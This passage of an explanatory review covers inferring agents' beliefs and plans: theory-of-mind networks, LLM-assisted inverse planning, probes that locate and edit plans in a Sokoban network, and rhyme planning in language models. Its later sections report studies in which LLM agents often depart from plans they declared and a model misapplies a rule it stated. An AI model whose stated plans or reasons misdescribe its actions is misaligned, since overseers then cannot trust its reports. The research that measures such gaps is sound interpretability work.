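The bottleneck network outperformed the control at every stage, and by about eight points on the full path. Both had the same labels, so the labels alone can't explain the difference.

The inverse-planning method in the last column combines how often the walker has visited each place with a formula that favours steps towards the destination. Doering and colleagues call it an informed version of Bayesian theory of mind, but it has no variable for beliefs. They treat its accuracy as an approximate upper limit because the simulated walkers move much as its formula assumes.

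On the standard test, where the combinations of beliefs were familiar to the network, the network was slightly more accurate than inverse planning at the halfway point (36.3% against 34.8%, or about seven walks in 480). With walkers that were new to the network, inverse planning led at the same point by 40.4% to 36.1%. Given the full path on the standard test, inverse planning was right 93.1% of the time and the network 55.6%, although by then the walker has arrived. The network averages over every step of the path, so the last position has little influence on its prediction. It was more accurate, at 58.5%, when it saw only the first 90% of the path.

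Results in an appendix make the bottleneck's lead over the control look less secure. With five training runs of each network instead of three, the control came out ahead, at 25.3% against 19.6%. When the researchers made false beliefs more common, the two networks were almost equal, at 30.2% and 30.5%. Doering and colleagues therefore claim that the bottleneck remains competitive, not that it always predicts better, and that it lets an engineer edit the beliefs and desires behind a prediction.

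### Editing a desire and editing a belief

To test the desires, the researchers replaced a walker's predicted preferences with those of a walker interested in only one category of place, such as food, and left the predicted beliefs and the path unchanged. Halfway along the path, this raised the total probability of places in that category by an average of 34 percentage points. A milder edit, which used the average predicted preferences of walkers who had chosen that category, raised it by about 15 points. A person told that the walker now wanted food would expect such an increase for food places.

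Editing beliefs had a much smaller effect. The researchers marked the walker's true destination as closed and the other three places in its category as open. The probability of that destination fell by an average of 1.5 points for familiar walkers and 2.4 points for new ones. To avoid counting many walks by one walker as separate evidence, the researchers also averaged the results for each walker first. The drop was then borderline for familiar walkers (p = 0.052) and still clear for new ones (p = 0.0006).

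In the simulator, a walker never sets out for a place it believes is closed. A network that had learned this rule would have cut the true destination's probability almost to zero. A fall of 1.5 points would be enough only if that probability was already very low, but the network ranked the true destination first in more than a third of the standard test walks. The belief entry evidently influences the prediction, but far less than a reader would expect from its label.

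The researchers also tested whether the simulated walker would respond to these edits in the same way as the network. They made the same edit to the walker's mental state in the simulator, had the walker draw a new destination, and compared this with the edited network's prediction. The table gives the results for familiar walkers halfway along the path.

| False beliefs in the data | Edited variable | Same destination | Simulator's destination in network's top five |
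|---|---|---|---|
| Few | Desire | 9.0% | 33.4% |
| Few | Belief | 8.9% | 37.2% |
| Many | Desire | 18.1% | 43.3% |
| Many | Belief | 6.4% | 34.7% |

The agreement in the last column was higher than chance in every case. But after an edit to desires, picking at random from the four places in the new category would match the simulator's destination 25% of the time, and the network's best result was 21.5%, for new walkers. One likely reason is that the network still uses the path so far as evidence, and that path points towards the old destination. The simulator draws the new destination without considering the path.

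The same appendix reports how the edits changed the probability of the original destination. When the data contained few false beliefs, marking the destination as closed slightly raised its probability, by between 0.1 and 0.2 points on average, rather than lowering it. Doering and colleagues describe their results as controlled counterfactual consistency and do not claim to predict behaviour under changed beliefs in general. Even that description seems generous for belief edits when false beliefs are rare.

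### Does a labelled variable mean what its label says?

The network's predicted beliefs matched the walkers' actual beliefs in 76.1% of entries. Walkers believed that only about 13 to 16% of places were closed, so a program that always answered "open" would be right about 85% of the time but would never find a false belief. The researchers therefore also report an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of places flagged as believed closed that are correct) and recall (the share of believed-closed places that the network flags). If a walker believes three places are closed, and the network flags three but gets only one right, its F1 score is 33.3%.

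The bottleneck network got the same score on the validation data and 39% on the test data. The paper compares the test result with the 0% that a program would get by always answering "open". Always answering "closed" would score about 24%, so the network has learned something about false beliefs, but not much.

Its score had fallen from 40.4% earlier in training as the network became better at predicting destinations. Training also uses the error in the predicted destination to adjust the part of the network that predicts beliefs. It can therefore push a belief entry towards a value that improves the final prediction but describes the walker's belief less accurately. The concept names in CW-Net, the driving network from the previous section, were unreliable too.

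The researchers also trained a version without belief predictions, and its accuracy was within one percentage point of the full network's. They argue that this is not a weakness, because each walker believes at most five places are closed and the belief entries are meant to let people ask what would happen if a belief changed. The first point is reasonable. When they trained on data with more false beliefs, the F1 score rose to 52% and edits to beliefs had larger effects, so scarce data probably explains part of the result. The second point is weaker, because being able to edit a belief is useful only if the edit changes the prediction in the right way.

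Even an accurate entry could have the wrong label outside the simulator. The network's evidence for "believes the gym is closed" is that the walker used to go there and has recently stopped. In the simulator, preferences never change, so only a belief can explain why the walker stopped. A real person might have injured her knee or lost interest, and her movements would look the same. The network could keep the same numbers and be just as accurate on real people while its "belief" entry reflected a mixture of beliefs, injuries and lost interest.

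Doering and colleagues accept that nobody has true labels for real people's beliefs, and suggest looking for indirect labels. For example, if someone changes her route only after a transport company announces a disruption, the timing is evidence that she had believed the service was running.

### Why behaviour is not enough

A person's movements are not enough to determine what she believes, what she wants, or how well she pursues it. Suppose the visitor takes the left staircase 88% of the time and the right one 12%. The probabilities in this table come from the goal recognition rule, in which the chance of a route is proportional to exp(−b × cost). A negative cost represents something she enjoys.

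| Explanation | b | Cost of left | Cost of right | Probability of left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She dislikes effort and usually avoids it | 1 | 5 | 7 | 0.88 |
| She dislikes effort half as much but avoids it more consistently | 2 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 0.88 |
| She enjoys effort and usually chooses what she enjoys less | −1 | −5 | −7 | 0.88 |

Watching her in other buildings would not help, because her choices depend only on b multiplied by the cost, and that product is the same in all three rows. A fourth explanation is that she goes left out of habit, without weighing anything up.

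Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann made a general version of this argument in 2018. They also argued that preferring the simplest explanation does not solve the problem, and the table suggests why. The third row is an absurd account of a person, but it is hardly more complicated than the first because it differs only in its minus signs.

Extra assumptions remove some of these possibilities. The food-truck model assumes β is positive, which rules out a student who seeks the lunch he likes least. It also subtracts 1 from the reward for each action, so a reward of 40 means the student would take up to 40 actions to get that lunch. Finally, it assumes his beliefs follow from what he could see. An observer who sees him walk past one truck and turn back after seeing another can infer a great deal about his preferences with these assumptions, but very little without them.

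Doering and colleagues give their network the walkers' actual beliefs and desires during training. They state that they do not claim anyone could recover these from the walkers' paths alone.

An experiment can also distinguish between some explanations. If someone tells the visitor that the cafeteria is open and she turns round, she had probably believed that it was closed. But we can conclude this only if we assume that she goes where she wants to go. "True of the agent" is therefore a harder standard for beliefs and desires than for destinations, which an observer can check by waiting to see where she goes.

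### Using a language model to write the agent model

Listing the possible beliefs and desires by hand is practical for a scenario with three food trucks but not for everyday situations. *AutoToM* and LAIP, two systems from 2025, use a language model to generate the list and a program to do the Bayesian calculation.

*Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham, 2025) presents a program called LAIP, in which the language model GPT-4o writes 20 hypotheses about a person's tastes in restaurants. At each step, GPT-4o also estimates how likely each possible move would be under each hypothesis. The program then uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each hypothesis based on the move the person actually made. In one test, the person walks until he can see that the Japanese restaurant is closed, then goes back to the Chinese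 one. LAIP gave a probability of 48.4% to the hypothesis that he likes Japanese food best, then Chinese, then Mexican. GPT-4o gave the same hypothesis 1.2% when it answered directly.

When GPT-4o supplied the estimates, LAIP's probabilities also correlated closely with those of a hand-written Bayesian model across ten such walks (r = 0.94). LAIP did less well on questions about people looking for objects in a flat, answering 67.5% correctly overall, compared with 61.7% for an earlier hybrid system and 74.0% for humans. When the person being watched had a false belief, LAIP answered only 46.6% correctly, compared with 68.0% for the earlier system.

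*AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) also lets the language model decide which variables the agent model needs. In one of its stories, a florist called Kavya sees some fresh roses, a monkey damages them without her noticing, and she starts making a bouquet with them. The question is whether she believes the roses are fresh. The first model contains the state of the roses, what Kavya observed and what she believes, and gives the answer "fresh" a probability of only 0.50. The system therefore adds her action and her goal, because starting the bouquet is evidence that she thinks the roses are fresh.

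It chooses between models with a utility score:

Utility = −(uncertainty of the answer) − α × (number of mental variables)

The uncertainty here is the entropy, which is 0.693 when two answers are equally likely and about 0.20 when one has a probability of 0.95. The score doesn't depend on whether the likelier answer is correct. A model that assigns a 95% probability to the roses being damaged gets the same score as one that assigns 95% to their being fresh, if both have the same number of variables. The system can therefore rank an explanation higher because it gives a more certain answer, even if that answer is wrong.

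*AutoToM* still performed well, averaging 80.9% across five sets of questions, compared with 63.4% for GPT-4o alone and 82.7% for a version with hand-specified variables. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer language models may gain less from the method. Zhang and colleagues report that *AutoToM*'s language model sometimes proposes irrelevant hypotheses, misjudges likelihoods when several hypotheses are similar, or leaves out a relevant variable.

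A third system, presented in *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025), keeps the planner. It uses a language model to turn instructions and pictures into an explicit description of the objects, the possible actions and their effects, and the agent's possible goals and beliefs. A planner then calculates how likely each action is. On the food-truck scenes, the system's answers correlated with people's at 0.80 for beliefs and 0.75 for desires. When the language model did the inference itself from the same kind of description, the correlations fell to 0.03 and 0.19. OpenAI's o3, a stronger language model, reached 0.52 and 0.45 without the description or the planner.

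| System | Source of the hypotheses | Source of the action probabilities | What a person can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food-truck model | Researchers | Planner | Beliefs, rewards, costs and the planning rule |
| ToMnet | None stated | Neural network | The predictions |
| Bottleneck network | Researchers' list of 24 places | Neural network, for destinations only | Predicted beliefs and preferences |
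| *AutoToM* and LAIP | Mostly a language model | Language model | Hypotheses, estimated probabilities and the final calculation |
| System of Ying and colleagues | Language model | Planner | The written model and everything calculated from it |

In *AutoToM* and LAIP, anyone can check that the final probabilities follow from the estimates, or change an estimate and recalculate. However, if LAIP assigns a move a probability of 0.8 under some hypothesis, no calculation shows why it isn't 0.6. The language model could generate a reason, but that would be another post-hoc explanation. If an engineer changed one estimate, it would also be hard to work out which others should change. A planner calculates every action's probability from one map and one set of costs, so lengthening a corridor changes all the affected probabilities together. With LAIP, the engineer would have to query the language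 model again for each estimate, and nothing guarantees that the new estimates would be consistent with each other.

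## Plans found inside a neural network that plays Sokoban

Doering and colleagues built entries for beliefs and preferences into their network and trained those entries on the true values. A network can also develop a plan that nobody built in. Guez, Mirza and colleagues (*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, 2019) trained a network to play Sokoban, the box-pushing puzzle used in the studies of human observers, and it played as though it planned ahead. Other researchers later found plans inside networks of this design, altered those plans, and worked out much of how one such network forms them.

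### A player without a planner

In Sokoban, the player can push boxes but not pull them, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The training levels were 10 by 10 squares, with walls around the edge, four boxes and four targets. The network received a picture of the board and chose a move. It earned 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for pushing a box onto a target. It lost 1 point for pushing a box off a target and a small amount for every move. Training adjusted the network's weights to increase its score. Researchers call the network *model-free* because nobody gave it the rules or a search program.

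The network has three layers and runs through all of them three times before each move. Each layer has a memory laid out like the board, with two sets of 32 numbers for each square. A *channel* is the grid formed by taking the same one of these numbers from every square.

After a billion training steps, the network solved 99% of ordinary test levels. Another network, with a built-in component for simulating future moves, solved 84%. Guez and colleagues then had their network take no action for up to ten steps at the start of harder levels, so that it could do more computation on the same picture. Its success rate rose by about 5%, while a simpler network did not improve.

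Guez and colleagues defined planning by its effects, such as coping with new layouts and benefiting from extra time, and the network meets that definition. This doesn't establish that the network contains a plan, because a set of rules of thumb that takes several passes to settle could also benefit from extra time.

### Reading future moves with a linear probe

A *linear probe* is a small model that researchers train to read one kind of information from a network's internal numbers. For each possible answer k, it computes a score:

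score of k = w_k · g

Here g is the list of internal numbers and w_k is the list of weights for answer k. For each answer, the probe multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the products to get a score. It then gives the answer with the highest score. Training changes only the probe, not the network.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained one probe to predict, for each square, the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it, and another to predict the direction in which the agent would next step onto it. Each probe could also predict "never". The researchers got the correct answers by watching the rest of each game. A probe with 32 inputs and five possible outputs had only 160 weights.

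Even a small probe might compute the answer itself instead of decoding it from the network. Bush and colleagues therefore trained the same kind of probe on the board alone, and it did far worse. When they drew the decoded directions as arrows, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets, though some were missing or wrong.

A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network may not use it. Suppose a network that predicts visitors' destinations stores the time of day in one of its numbers, and most people go to the cafeteria at noon. A probe could predict "cafeteria" from that number even if no later calculation depended on it. To test whether the network uses the information, researchers have to change the number and see whether the output changes accordingly.

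### Changing the plan

Bush and colleagues made this test on levels with a short route and a long one. The network normally took the short route. To redirect it, they added the probe's weights for the desired answer to the memory of a square:

new g = g + w_k

They added the "never" weights to the squares on the short route at every step. They also added the weights for the direction leading along the long route to that route's first square. Half the levels had two possible paths for the agent, and the other half had two possible routes for a box. The intervention counted as successful only if the network solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the test with random weights of similar size. The table gives the success rates on 200 levels of each type.

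| Layer changed | Agent's path, probe weights | Agent's path, random weights | Box's route, probe weights | Box's route, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random weights often worked too, perhaps because any large disturbance on the short route can make the network avoid that route. The 56.2% in the first layer is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. The gap between 80.6% and 4.1% in the third layer, however, is hard to explain unless the network uses the decoded directions.

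These levels were handmade and offered only two routes. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained their own network of the same design and ran similar tests on difficult levels from a standard collection. Their probe for box directions identified at least 90% of pushes 50 steps before they happened. The table compares how well each probe predicted the future (its F1 score) with how often changing the network through that probe changed the agent's action as intended.

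| What the probe predicts | F1 score | Average effect | Best-case effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of box pushes | 86.4% | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of agent's steps | 72.3% | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box | 74.2% | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target | 54.3% | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The best-case column counts a success if at least one of the alternative directions worked. Taufeeque and colleagues added it because changing a box's direction often failed when the new push would have trapped a box.

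Taufeeque and colleagues found that the probe for the agent's steps predicted well but had little influence on behaviour. This seems to conflict with the success rates above 90% that Bush and colleagues reported, but the two tests were very different. Bush and colleagues changed every square along the short route at every step, whereas Taufeeque and colleagues changed only the current square and looked for an effect on the agent's action.

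A low score also doesn't prove that the network ignores the information. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) later found in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* that the probes had given weight to some channels that were merely correlated with future moves. When they changed the relevant channels directly, the best-case score for the agent's steps rose from 20.7% to 53.2%. They attribute much of the remaining shortfall to cases where the agent was pushing a box, when the network relies on the box channels instead.

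### Pacing in circles

The probes also suggest why extra time helps. When Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five steps, the decoded plan steadily became better at predicting the agent's later actions.

The network often takes extra time to plan without being forced to. At the start of a level, the agent sometimes walks in a small circle without touching a box, although every step reduces its reward. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) recorded 13,702 of these cycles. The decoded plan had an F1 score of 51% when a cycle began, compared with 68% at matched moments outside cycles, and it improved faster during the cycle. When the researchers made the agent wait for six steps first, about three quarters of the early cycles disappeared.

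A recogniser that compares plan costs would treat this circle as wasted effort under every goal, as it did with the visitor who walked in a loop. Someone who can read the network's memory can explain the circle better, because they can see that the plan is unfinished.

### How the network constructs a route

The 2025 study went beyond decoding the plan and examined the weights that produce it. Taufeeque and colleagues visually inspected all 96 channels in one set of the network's memory and sorted them into groups.

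| Group | Channels | What a high value means |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | A box will leave this square in a certain direction |
| Agent movement | 10 | The agent will leave this square in a certain direction |
| Combined paths | 29 | A mixture of two or more directions |
| Next action | 8 | The agent's next move |
| Objects | 8 | Mainly the targets, sometimes the agent or boxes |
| No label | 21 | Unclear |

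The first three groups are called *path channels*, and the plan is a pattern of high values in them. If a box has to go down twice and then right twice, a "box down" channel is active on the first two squares of its route and a "box right" channel on the next two.

The network extends these routes with *kernels*, small grids of weights that calculate a square's new value from its own value and those of its neighbours. Suppose a box is on square 1 of a corridor and a target is on square 6, so the box has to move right from each of squares 1 to 5. In a simplified version, one kernel activates square 1, where the box is, and another activates square 5, just before the target. A forward kernel then extends the route right from square 1 to square 2, while a backward kernel extends it left from square 5 to square 4.

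| "Box right" channel | Square 1 | Square 2 | Square 3 | Square 4 | Square 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | Active | | | | Active |
| After one extension | Active | Active | | Active | Active |
| After two extensions | Active | Active | Active | Active | Active |

Other kernels produce turns by passing activity from one direction's channel to another's. These kernels have smaller weights, so the network tends to turn only when it cannot continue straight.

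This process fits another result from Bush and colleagues. They built levels in which pushing the nearest box onto its target would block a corridor that the agent still needed. When the corridor was two squares long, the network solved at least half the levels without extra time. When it was 14 squares long, the network needed three extra steps to solve that many, as one would expect if the route has to spread back from the far end.

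Walls produce negative values, which stop routes from passing through the walls. The kernels also carry these values back along a route that has reached a dead end, weakening it until another route can replace it. To test this, Taufeeque and colleagues made the negative values positive. On one level, the network's plan then went through a wall. Across a larger sample, the change stopped failing routes from weakening in 85% of cases in the channels for distant moves, but in only 49% in the channels for the next ten or so moves. The researchers think other mechanisms also use negative values in the channels for nearer moves.

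When two routes start from the same square in different directions, their channels suppress each other, and the more active one wins. The researchers built a level where going down then right was exactly as good as going right then down, and one route soon suppressed the other. When they removed the connections between the two channels, both routes stayed active.

The network usually chooses the shorter route because short routes tend to be complete sooner, not because it compares lengths. Taufeeque and colleagues showed this by starting the network with two partly built routes, one 13 squares long and the other 7. The network chose the longer route when both were two squares from completion, but chose the shorter one when the longer route had three squares left and the shorter had two. Saying that the network took a route because it was the shortest would therefore be plausible for most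 of its choices, but fairly misleading about how it made them.

It is less clear whether this process counts as search. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues looked for a value the network assigned to each plan, found none, and concluded with low confidence that the network does not search by comparing plans. Their 2025 paper describes competing routes and suggests that the strength of a route's activity works somewhat like a value. Bush and colleagues call the process a form of search from both ends.

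### Making plans reach further

An explanation of the mechanism should also predict what happens on boards the network never saw in training. The layers can process a board of any size, but the final part of the network accepts only 10 by 10 boards. For larger boards, the researchers replaced that part with a small probe that read the next move from the last layer. On the original boards, the probe and the final part agreed 77.9% of the time.

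In the 2024 study, the modified network solved only 64 of the 484 levels that were more than ten squares in both directions. It also failed on long zigzag corridors once the board reached 16 by 16. The 2025 study found that activity faded as a route grew, and that the plan could not extend beyond about 10 to 15 squares.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that each square keeps 85% of the previous square's activity. About 20% is left after 10 squares and less than 1% after 30. Multiplying the weights by 1.2 raises the 85% to 102%, so the activity no longer fades. It wouldn't grow forever, because the network limits how large its values can become.

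Taufeeque and colleagues tried this by multiplying the kernels that update the network's memory by 1.2, without further training. The network could then solve the zigzag levels up to 25 by 25. It also solved a 40-by-40 version of a level that it had solved at 20 by 20 but not at 30 by 30. The main text gives the factor for the 40-by-40 level as 1.4, but according to the appendix, the factor that worked was 1.2. At 1.4, the appendix adds, the plan got stuck in a loop and activity elsewhere became chaotic.

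This is the most convincing test of the account, because the researchers used the account to diagnose a failure and then correct it. They could not have learned which weights to strengthen from a method that only highlighted important squares.

### How much of the network the account covers

Taufeeque and colleagues labelled 75 of the 96 channels, but the number of labels doesn't show how much of the network's behaviour they explain. The researchers also erased what channels had stored from earlier steps and let the network recalculate their values from the current board. Doing this to all 59 path channels lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered it by 41.3%, compared with 10.5% for the 37 non-path channels. The path channels evidently hold most of the long-term plan, though the other channels also contribute to performance.

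Some labels are also rough. Predictions from a simple formula based on the board and the future moves had an average correlation of 0.66 with the values in the box-movement channels and 0.51 with those in the agent-movement channels. The researchers regard these figures as lower limits because the formula could not represent gradual changes or rejected routes.

The account doesn't explain when the agent switches from one box to another, or why moving an obstacle or the agent by one square sometimes changes the chosen plan. The researchers found similar channels and kernels in four more networks of the same design, so the mechanism isn't specific to one training run. Networks with a different design might solve the same puzzle in another way.

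### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

Language models produce text one word or word fragment at a time, so it isn't obvious that they plan either. A rhyming couplet is a convenient test. The model might choose the rhyming word only when it reaches the end of the second line, or it might choose the word first and write the line to end with it.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported evidence that their model Claude 3.5 Haiku chooses a rhyme word before writing the line that ends with it. According to *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026), they suppressed the model's internal features for the planned word and added those for another. This changed the ending only when they did it at the line break before the second line, several words before the rhyme. The timing matters because a change that worked only at the last word would not be evidence of planning.

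The follow-up studies of 2026 had mixed results. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) trained linear probes to predict the rhyme word. The probes did better at the line break than at later positions in the second line, but in the Qwen3 and Llama-3 families the difference was clear only in the largest model. A probe at the line break might also benefit from information about the first line's last word, which already determines the sound of the rhyme.

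Interventions avoid this problem by testing whether the rest of the line changes. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) altered features for the rhyme and measured how soon the new line departed from the original. Random sampling also changes the wording, so the study used it as a baseline. Altering the features changed the earlier words more than sampling did in models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, but not in models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion. In *What's the plan?* (2026), steering the model Gemma2 9B towards words that rhyme with "light" also tended to change the words leading up to the ending.

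*Planning or Improvisation?* got a very different result when it added a rhyme word's features throughout the writing of a line. The injected word appeared in 1,545 lines and was the first word in 1,540 of them. The intervention never redirected the rhyme. These features seem to make the model write a word immediately rather than lead up to it. The study tested openly available models, so it does not refute the result for Claude. It also acknowledges that it could detect a plan only if features of this kind revealed it.

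Even the positive results are more limited than those for Sokoban. They concern one word at the end of a line, whereas the Sokoban results cover dozens of moves. These experiments also do not show how the model finds the words that lead to that final word.

### What the analysis required

The Sokoban studies show that a post-hoc method can recover a plan from a learned system. The network uses the decoded moves in its computation, changing them usually changes its behaviour, and the account of how they form led to a repair that worked on larger boards. An explanation based on the path channels therefore passes all three tests applied to the plan-based systems.

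Finding these plans took a great deal of work, even in a small network. The version that Taufeeque and colleagues studied has 1.29 million parameters, and they still had to inspect its channels one by one. They also had unusual advantages. Sokoban has four moves and visible rules, and the network's memory has the same layout as the board, so the researchers knew which squares and directions to look for. In a network without such a layout, a probe might fail because there is no plan or because the researchers looked for the wrong thing.

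The recovered plan also gives an engineer less information than a planner's would. It shows which route the network is about to take and sometimes which route it rejected. But the path channels don't contain total route lengths, so they can't show how much longer the rejected route was. A planner can calculate that difference directly from its map.

In Sokoban, the network is the agent, so a true explanation of the network is also true of the agent. If a route to the cafeteria were found inside a network trained to predict where visitors go, it would explain only the network's prediction.

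## Language-model agents that state a plan before acting

A language-model agent is a program that repeatedly prompts a language model for the next action, carries out that action and feeds the result back to the model. Many such agents write a plan before they start. For example, a language model running a delivery robot in the office building might write this plan: collect the parcel at reception, take it to the lecture hall, get a signature, return to reception.

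The written plan looks like a planner's output, but the language model wrote the steps one word at a time instead of computing them from actions, effects and costs. Before each action, the model rereads the steps along with the rest of its input, and it may then depart from them. The written plan is a plan representation, in the sense used so far, only if the robot's actions are computed from it. If it merely comes before the actions, it is closer to a forecast of them.

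### Declared plans and executed plans

*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) tested three models: DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B. The tasks came from ALFWorld (chores in a simulated house described in text), Mind2Web and WebArena (tasks on websites), and SWE-bench Verified (fixing bugs in real software).

In one condition, the model wrote a plan, then repeatedly thought, took one action and read the result. The plan stayed in its input, but nothing forced the model to follow it. In the other condition, the model named one of four planning modes, and an ordinary program then controlled the order of work.

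| Mode | What the controlling program does |
|---|---|
| Predefined | Runs a complete list of steps without changing it |
| Sequential | Runs one step, then lets the model revise the rest |
| Hierarchical | Splits the task into subgoals and hands them to separate workers |
| Search | Tries up to four rival plans, each from a fresh start, and keeps the attempt that a judging model rates best |

A rule-based checker compared the free agents' actions with their planned steps to test whether they kept to their plans. A run passed only if every checkable step appeared in the planned order, though other actions could come in between. The table shows the percentage of runs that passed, as a range across the three models.

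| Tasks | All plans | 4–5 steps | 6–7 steps | 8–10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 21.5–27.4 | 36.5–49.6 | 4.8–21.4 | 0–1.2 |
| Mind2Web | 28.2–44.6 | 24.8–39.2 | 13.4–31.2 | 8.6–12.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 12.1–25.4 | 13.3–25.6 | 4.1–15.5 | 5.6–21.2 |
| WebArena | 42.2–67.9 | 59.1–68.7 | 39.7–64.1 | 18.4–52.3 |

The paper's abstract gives a range of 22–45% for three of the collections, but its results go as low as 12.1%, for Gemma on SWE-bench Verified. The abstract leaves out WebArena, for which the paper's table gives 42.2–67.9% and its text gives 65.6–69.1%. The free agents still departed from most of their plans on three of the four collections, but the exact range deserves little weight.

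### What the order test measures

An all-or-nothing test gets harder as plans get longer, even if the agent is equally reliable at every step. If each step had an independent 77% chance of matching, about 31% of plans with an average of 4.5 steps would pass, 18% of those with 6.5 steps, and 10% of those with nine. Qwen's results on Mind2Web were 31.5, 17.9 and 8.6%, so plan length alone could explain that decline. On ALFWorld, Qwen's pass rate fell much faster, from 36.5 to 9.5 and then 1.2%. Longer plans there do seem to be harder to follow, perhaps partly because the agent had only 24 actions.

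The test also counts harmless changes as failures. If the plan is to carry two pillows to the sofa one at a time, a robot that carries both at once would fail, even though it finishes sooner. The sequential mode raises a bigger problem. It allows the agent to revise its remaining steps as it learns more, but the checker still compares the agent's actions with the original list, even when the agent declared this mode and followed it. On ALFWorld, DeepSeek declared the sequential mode for at least 107 of the 134 tasks.

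An agent's actions can also match its plan even if the agent ignored the plan. For example, an agent has to pick up a mug before washing it, and wash it before putting a clean mug in the coffee machine, so it would often perform these steps in the planned order anyway. A more direct test would be to edit the plan, such as by swapping two steps that could go in either order, and see whether the agent's actions swapped as well.

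People also find it hard to judge whether an agent followed its plan. Two annotators judged 100 ALFWorld runs and agreed on 71 of them, a kappa of 0.35, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The checker agreed with the annotators about as well as they agreed with each other, with kappas of 0.31 and 0.34. It was therefore no worse than a human judge, but nobody in this study had a precise idea of what following a plan means.

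### Where the extra successes came from

Imposing the search mode on every task, whatever mode DeepSeek had declared, raised its success rate on ALFWorld from 48% to 92%. When the program enforced the mode that DeepSeek itself chose, the success rate was 72%. The table gives DeepSeek's success rates in percent.

| Tasks | No plan | Plan written, not enforced | Model's own mode enforced | Best single mode enforced |
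|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 44.0 | 48.0 | 72.1 | 91.8 (search) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 38.4 | 36.0 | 41.5 | 44.2 (hierarchical) |
| WebArena | 45.5 | 47.2 | 46.0 | 58.0 (search) |
| Mind2Web | 5.8 | 3.8 | 5.1 | 5.7 (search) |

Writing a plan without enforcing it made little difference, and on two collections the agents did slightly better with no plan.

The search mode has an advantage because it tries about three plans per task. Oota and colleagues therefore ran the agent without a plan three times on each task and had the same judge pick the best attempt. On ALFWorld, this raised DeepSeek's success rate from 44.0% to 52.6%, about a fifth of the gain from search. For Qwen, the extra attempts produced about half of the gain. On SWE-bench Verified, three attempts without a plan did slightly better than search for both models. Extra attempts therefore explain part of the difference,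 and how much they explain depends on the model and the task. Each attempt in search mode starts from a fresh environment, so a robot whose actions cannot be undone could not use this mode.

The large gains for DeepSeek and Qwen came from modes that also divide up the work or try alternatives, and these modes call the language model more often, so the gains should not be credited to plan-following alone. The predefined mode, which binds an agent most tightly to its plan, helped these two models less. On ALFWorld, it raised DeepSeek's success rate from 48.0% with the unenforced plan to 55.6%, and Qwen's from 54.0% to 55.0%. On WebArena, it lowered DeepSeek's by ten points. Gemma is the exception, rising from 15.3% to 51.5% on ALFWorld.

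### A correct rule and the wrong move

A plan has many steps, so an agent's actions can differ from it at many points. A single decision is easier to examine. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, had language models play Texas Hold'em poker and examined separately whether a model's stated decision follows from its reasoning and whether its move matches that decision.

The answer to the second question depended heavily on how the announced decision was identified. One program searched the model's free text for phrases such as "should raise" and took the last match as the decision. By this measure, the model's move differed from its announced decision in 26.4% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 22.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Wang then had the models put the decision on a separate, labelled line. The mismatch rate fell to 0.7% for Haiku and 1.8% for Flash-Lite, and was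 1.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner. The phrase search had often picked up options that the model had mentioned only in passing.

The labelled decision therefore predicts the move very well. It may not cause the move, because the model writes the label immediately before the move and may already have computed both. To test whether it does, one could change "raise" to "fold" on that line and check whether the move changes too.

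To examine the reasoning, Wang asked the models to write down two numbers and a rule. *Equity* is the chance of winning the hand. *Pot odds* are the price of staying in, divided by the pot after paying it, so paying 10 into a pot of 50 gives 10/60, or 0.167. The rule is:

- fold if equity is below the pot odds;
- raise if equity exceeds the pot odds by more than 0.05;
- otherwise call, which means paying to stay in without raising.

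In one hand, Haiku estimated its equity at 0.42 and the pot odds at 0.167, and restated the rule correctly. The rule required a raise, since 0.42 is well above the threshold of 0.217. Haiku called instead, and its stated reason was that the hand had only marginal strength.

Wang compared each of the model's decisions with the decision the rule gives when a program estimates the equity by simulation. The table classifies the errors the model made after writing down all the necessary parts.

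| Source of the error | Claude Haiku 4.5 (653 errors) | DeepSeek-Reasoner (466 errors) |
|---|---|---|
| Equity estimate wrong by more than 0.15 | 37.8% | 51.5% |
| Rule stated correctly, then misapplied | 33.4% | 8.4% |
| Close to a threshold | 28.8% | 40.1% |

99.5% of Haiku's misapplications of the rule were too cautious. If it had simply been bad at comparing numbers, its misapplications would have gone both ways. When Wang told it to apply the rule mechanically and not comment on the quality of the hand, misapplications fell from 13.9% to 6.8% of its decisions. Some other consideration was evidently also influencing those decisions, and the instruction reduced that influence without eliminating it.

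The prompt had supplied the rule, so Haiku may have been copying it out as requested without adopting it. Haiku's caution may also be good poker, since the rule is crude. Even so, the rule doesn't explain Haiku's moves, because someone who read "raise if equity exceeds the pot odds by more than 0.05" as the reason for them would wrongly predict a raise in these cases. A short program containing the same three lines would also get its equity estimates wrong, but it would never misapply the rule.

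### Hints, cuts and inserted errors

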